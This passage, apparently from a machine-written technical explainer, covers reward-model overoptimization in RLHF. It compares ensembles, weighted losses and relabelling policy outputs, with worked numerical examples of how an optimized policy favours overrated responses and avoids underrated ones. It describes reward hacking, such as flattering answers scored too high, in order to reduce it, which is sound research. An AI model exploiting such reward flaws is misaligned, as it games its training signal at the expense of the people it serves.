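A stronger model can serve as that source, but its own random errors then look exactly like an error that all ensemble members share. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two references with unrelated errors, such as an automatic checker and a separate judge. They measure the ensemble's errors against each reference, and the covariance between the two sets of measurements is unaffected by the references' own random errors.

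Averaging reduces the part of the optimizer's curse that comes from independent noise. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance reduces it further, but also lowers the scores of excellent responses that are unfamiliar enough to make the models disagree, adding to the underrating that compression already causes. A full ensemble of five also requires the computation to train and run five models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this computation by giving a single network three output layers. This network performed about as well as three separate models and needed one pass over the training data, compared with three for each separate model.

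All these experiments used reward models trained on comparisons. The method should be slightly easier to apply to regression models, because their scores are already on the rating scale and a developer can take the minimum or the variance without aligning them first.

### More weight on high-scoring responses

Instead of limiting the optimizer, developers can make the fit more accurate at the top by giving some training examples extra weight:

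$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i}\sum_i v_i\,\bigl(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-r_i\bigr)^2.$$

The effect of the weights $v_i$ depends heavily on whether they are based on the ratings or on the inputs. Of the long, confident proofs from earlier, half deserve a 5 and half a 1. If examples rated 5 get three times the weight, the best prediction is (3 × 5 + 1)/4 = 4, though the proofs are still worth 3 on average. This reduces compression, because the correct proofs get scores closer to what they deserve, but it also creates an optimizer's curse that wasn't there before. Pettersson and colleagues' modified loss involved the same trade-off.

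Weights that depend only on the prompt and response, or on an earlier model's predicted reward, avoid this. Proofs that the network can't tell apart all get the same weight, so the best prediction stays at 3. Such weights can still reduce errors that come from regularization. In the earlier ridge example, counting each example with invented material ten times would move the fitted weight on invented material from −0.4 to about −1.4, closer to the correct −2.

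Extra weight can't supply information that the data lack. If 100 of 10,000 examples get 100 times the weight of the others, they carry about half of the total weight. A weighted average over the whole dataset is then only as precise as an average of about 390 equally weighted ratings, and the network may fit the noise in those 100 labels. Extra weight also doesn't help a model that is too simple. In the example where a straight line predicts the effect of a dose, any upward slope still makes the highest dose look best.

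New labels for high-scoring responses are better than extra weight because they add information. They can correct both kinds of error at the top, such as a flattering answer scored too high or a proof scored too low. With several ratings of each response, the model can also learn to separate outstanding responses from excellent ones. This approach requires finding strong examples and labelling them. Zhang and colleagues got their examples from stronger models when they refined their rubrics.

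### Labelling what the policy produces now

Labelling the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model largely removed the collapse in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. But an optimizer's outputs reveal overrated responses while leaving underrated ones hidden, and this imbalance can be very large.

Suppose ordinary responses have a predicted and true reward of 3. One response in 1,000 is overrated, with a predicted reward of 5 but a true reward of 1, and another one in 1,000 is underrated, with a predicted reward of 1 but a true reward of 5. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an overrated response relative to an ordinary one by $e^{4}$, about 55, and divides the odds of an underrated response by the same number.

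| | Base policy | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overrated responses in 1,000 labels | 1 | 52 |
| Underrated responses in 1,000 labels | 1 | 0.02 |

Of a thousand labelled outputs from the optimized policy, about 52 would be of the overrated kind, enough to correct its score. The underrated kind would turn up about once in 57,000 outputs. More rounds of labelling wouldn't help, because the policy will rarely produce those responses as long as their score stays at 1. Labelling the base policy's outputs would find them 57 times as often.

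Because of this asymmetry, a retrained reward model can look well calibrated on everything the policy produces and still underrate better responses. The audit has the same weakness if it labels only the top scores. To find underrated responses, developers also have to label random samples from the base policy, answers by experts or stronger models, or responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Most of those labels will only confirm that a mediocre response is mediocre. In the example, random sampling takes about 1,000 labels to find each underrated response.

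Choosing which responses to label by ensemble disagreement misses excellent responses that every ensemble member underrates, because they cause no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which this method did no better than random selection for language reward models. Expert answers and outputs from stronger models may be more useful, provided the reward model doesn't simply learn their style, because they can include excellent responses that the current policy almost never produces.
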